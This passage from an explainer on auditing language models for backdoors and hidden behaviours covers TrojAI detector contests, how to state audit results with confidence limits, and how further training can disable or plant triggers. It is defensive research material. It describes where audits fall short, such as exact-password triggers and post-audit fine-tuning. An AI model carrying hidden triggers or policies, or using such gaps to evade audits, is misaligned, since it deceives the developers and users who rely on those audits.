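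Each test of an audit also needs new planted behaviours. Teams in TrojAI could submit a detector about every 12 hours and adjust it based on its score, so the organisers held back another set of models to check whether the detectors had become too specialised. An audit team that has seen last year's planted behaviours will do better on similar ones this year, but not necessarily on real hidden behaviours.

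### Wording the result

An audit result can be correct and still mislead if it leaves out the conditions that make it true. A complete statement gives the kind of behaviour that the auditors looked for, the distribution of inputs they used, the limit on the rate and the level of confidence. It also says what access they had and what they didn't cover. For the example model, a sound statement might read:

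> We sent this version of the model 3 million prompts, drawn at random from customers' conversations in June, and looked for hidden advertising in the replies. Our automated grader, which catches about 90% of such advertising, found none. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1.1 in a million prompts of this kind produce it. In a separate blind test using chat alone, our auditors found 12 of 20 planted topic-based policies and three that nobody had planted. If unplanted policies are as easy to find as planted ones, at most nine more remain, with 95% confidence. We did not look for passwords or other exact triggers, try prompts written by someone who knows a trigger, or test versions of the model with further training or added adapters.

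The limit of 1.1 in a million comes from the 3/n rule, adjusted for a grader that misses a tenth of the advertising. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so a reader should have at least 90% confidence that both hold. The statement doesn't rule out the wide range of lower trigger rates that random testing can't reach.

An unsound statement might read: "We tested the model on 3 million prompts and inspected its weights. It contains no backdoors." Even if every prompt were 1,000 tokens long, the prompts would contain at most 3 billion different five-token strings, about one in 100 trillion of those possible. Mentioning the weight inspection adds little unless the auditors say how many planted backdoors the same inspection found. Changing "It contains no backdoors" to "We found no backdoors" would make the statement accurate, but readers still couldn't tell how much that result means.

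The TrojAI report contains both kinds of wording. A chapter on detection methods presents one program's perfect score in the round with 24 models as proof that the program is effective. The chapter on weaker backdoors shows that a perfect score in that round did not guarantee good results when triggers worked less reliably. Both chapters are consistent with the claim that the program correctly ranked 12 test models whose backdoors, if they had any, worked at least 95% of the time. The report is more careful about removing backdoors, concluding that existing methods can reduce the threat but that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean.

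Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their benchmark's training methods best represents the difficulty of auditing future models, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

An audit's findings also apply only to the weights that the auditors examined. In the study of eight backdoors, 20 training steps aimed at one trigger disabled several others, and 50 steps planted all eight. A developer who trains the model further after an audit, even to fix problems the auditors found, needs to repeat the tests.
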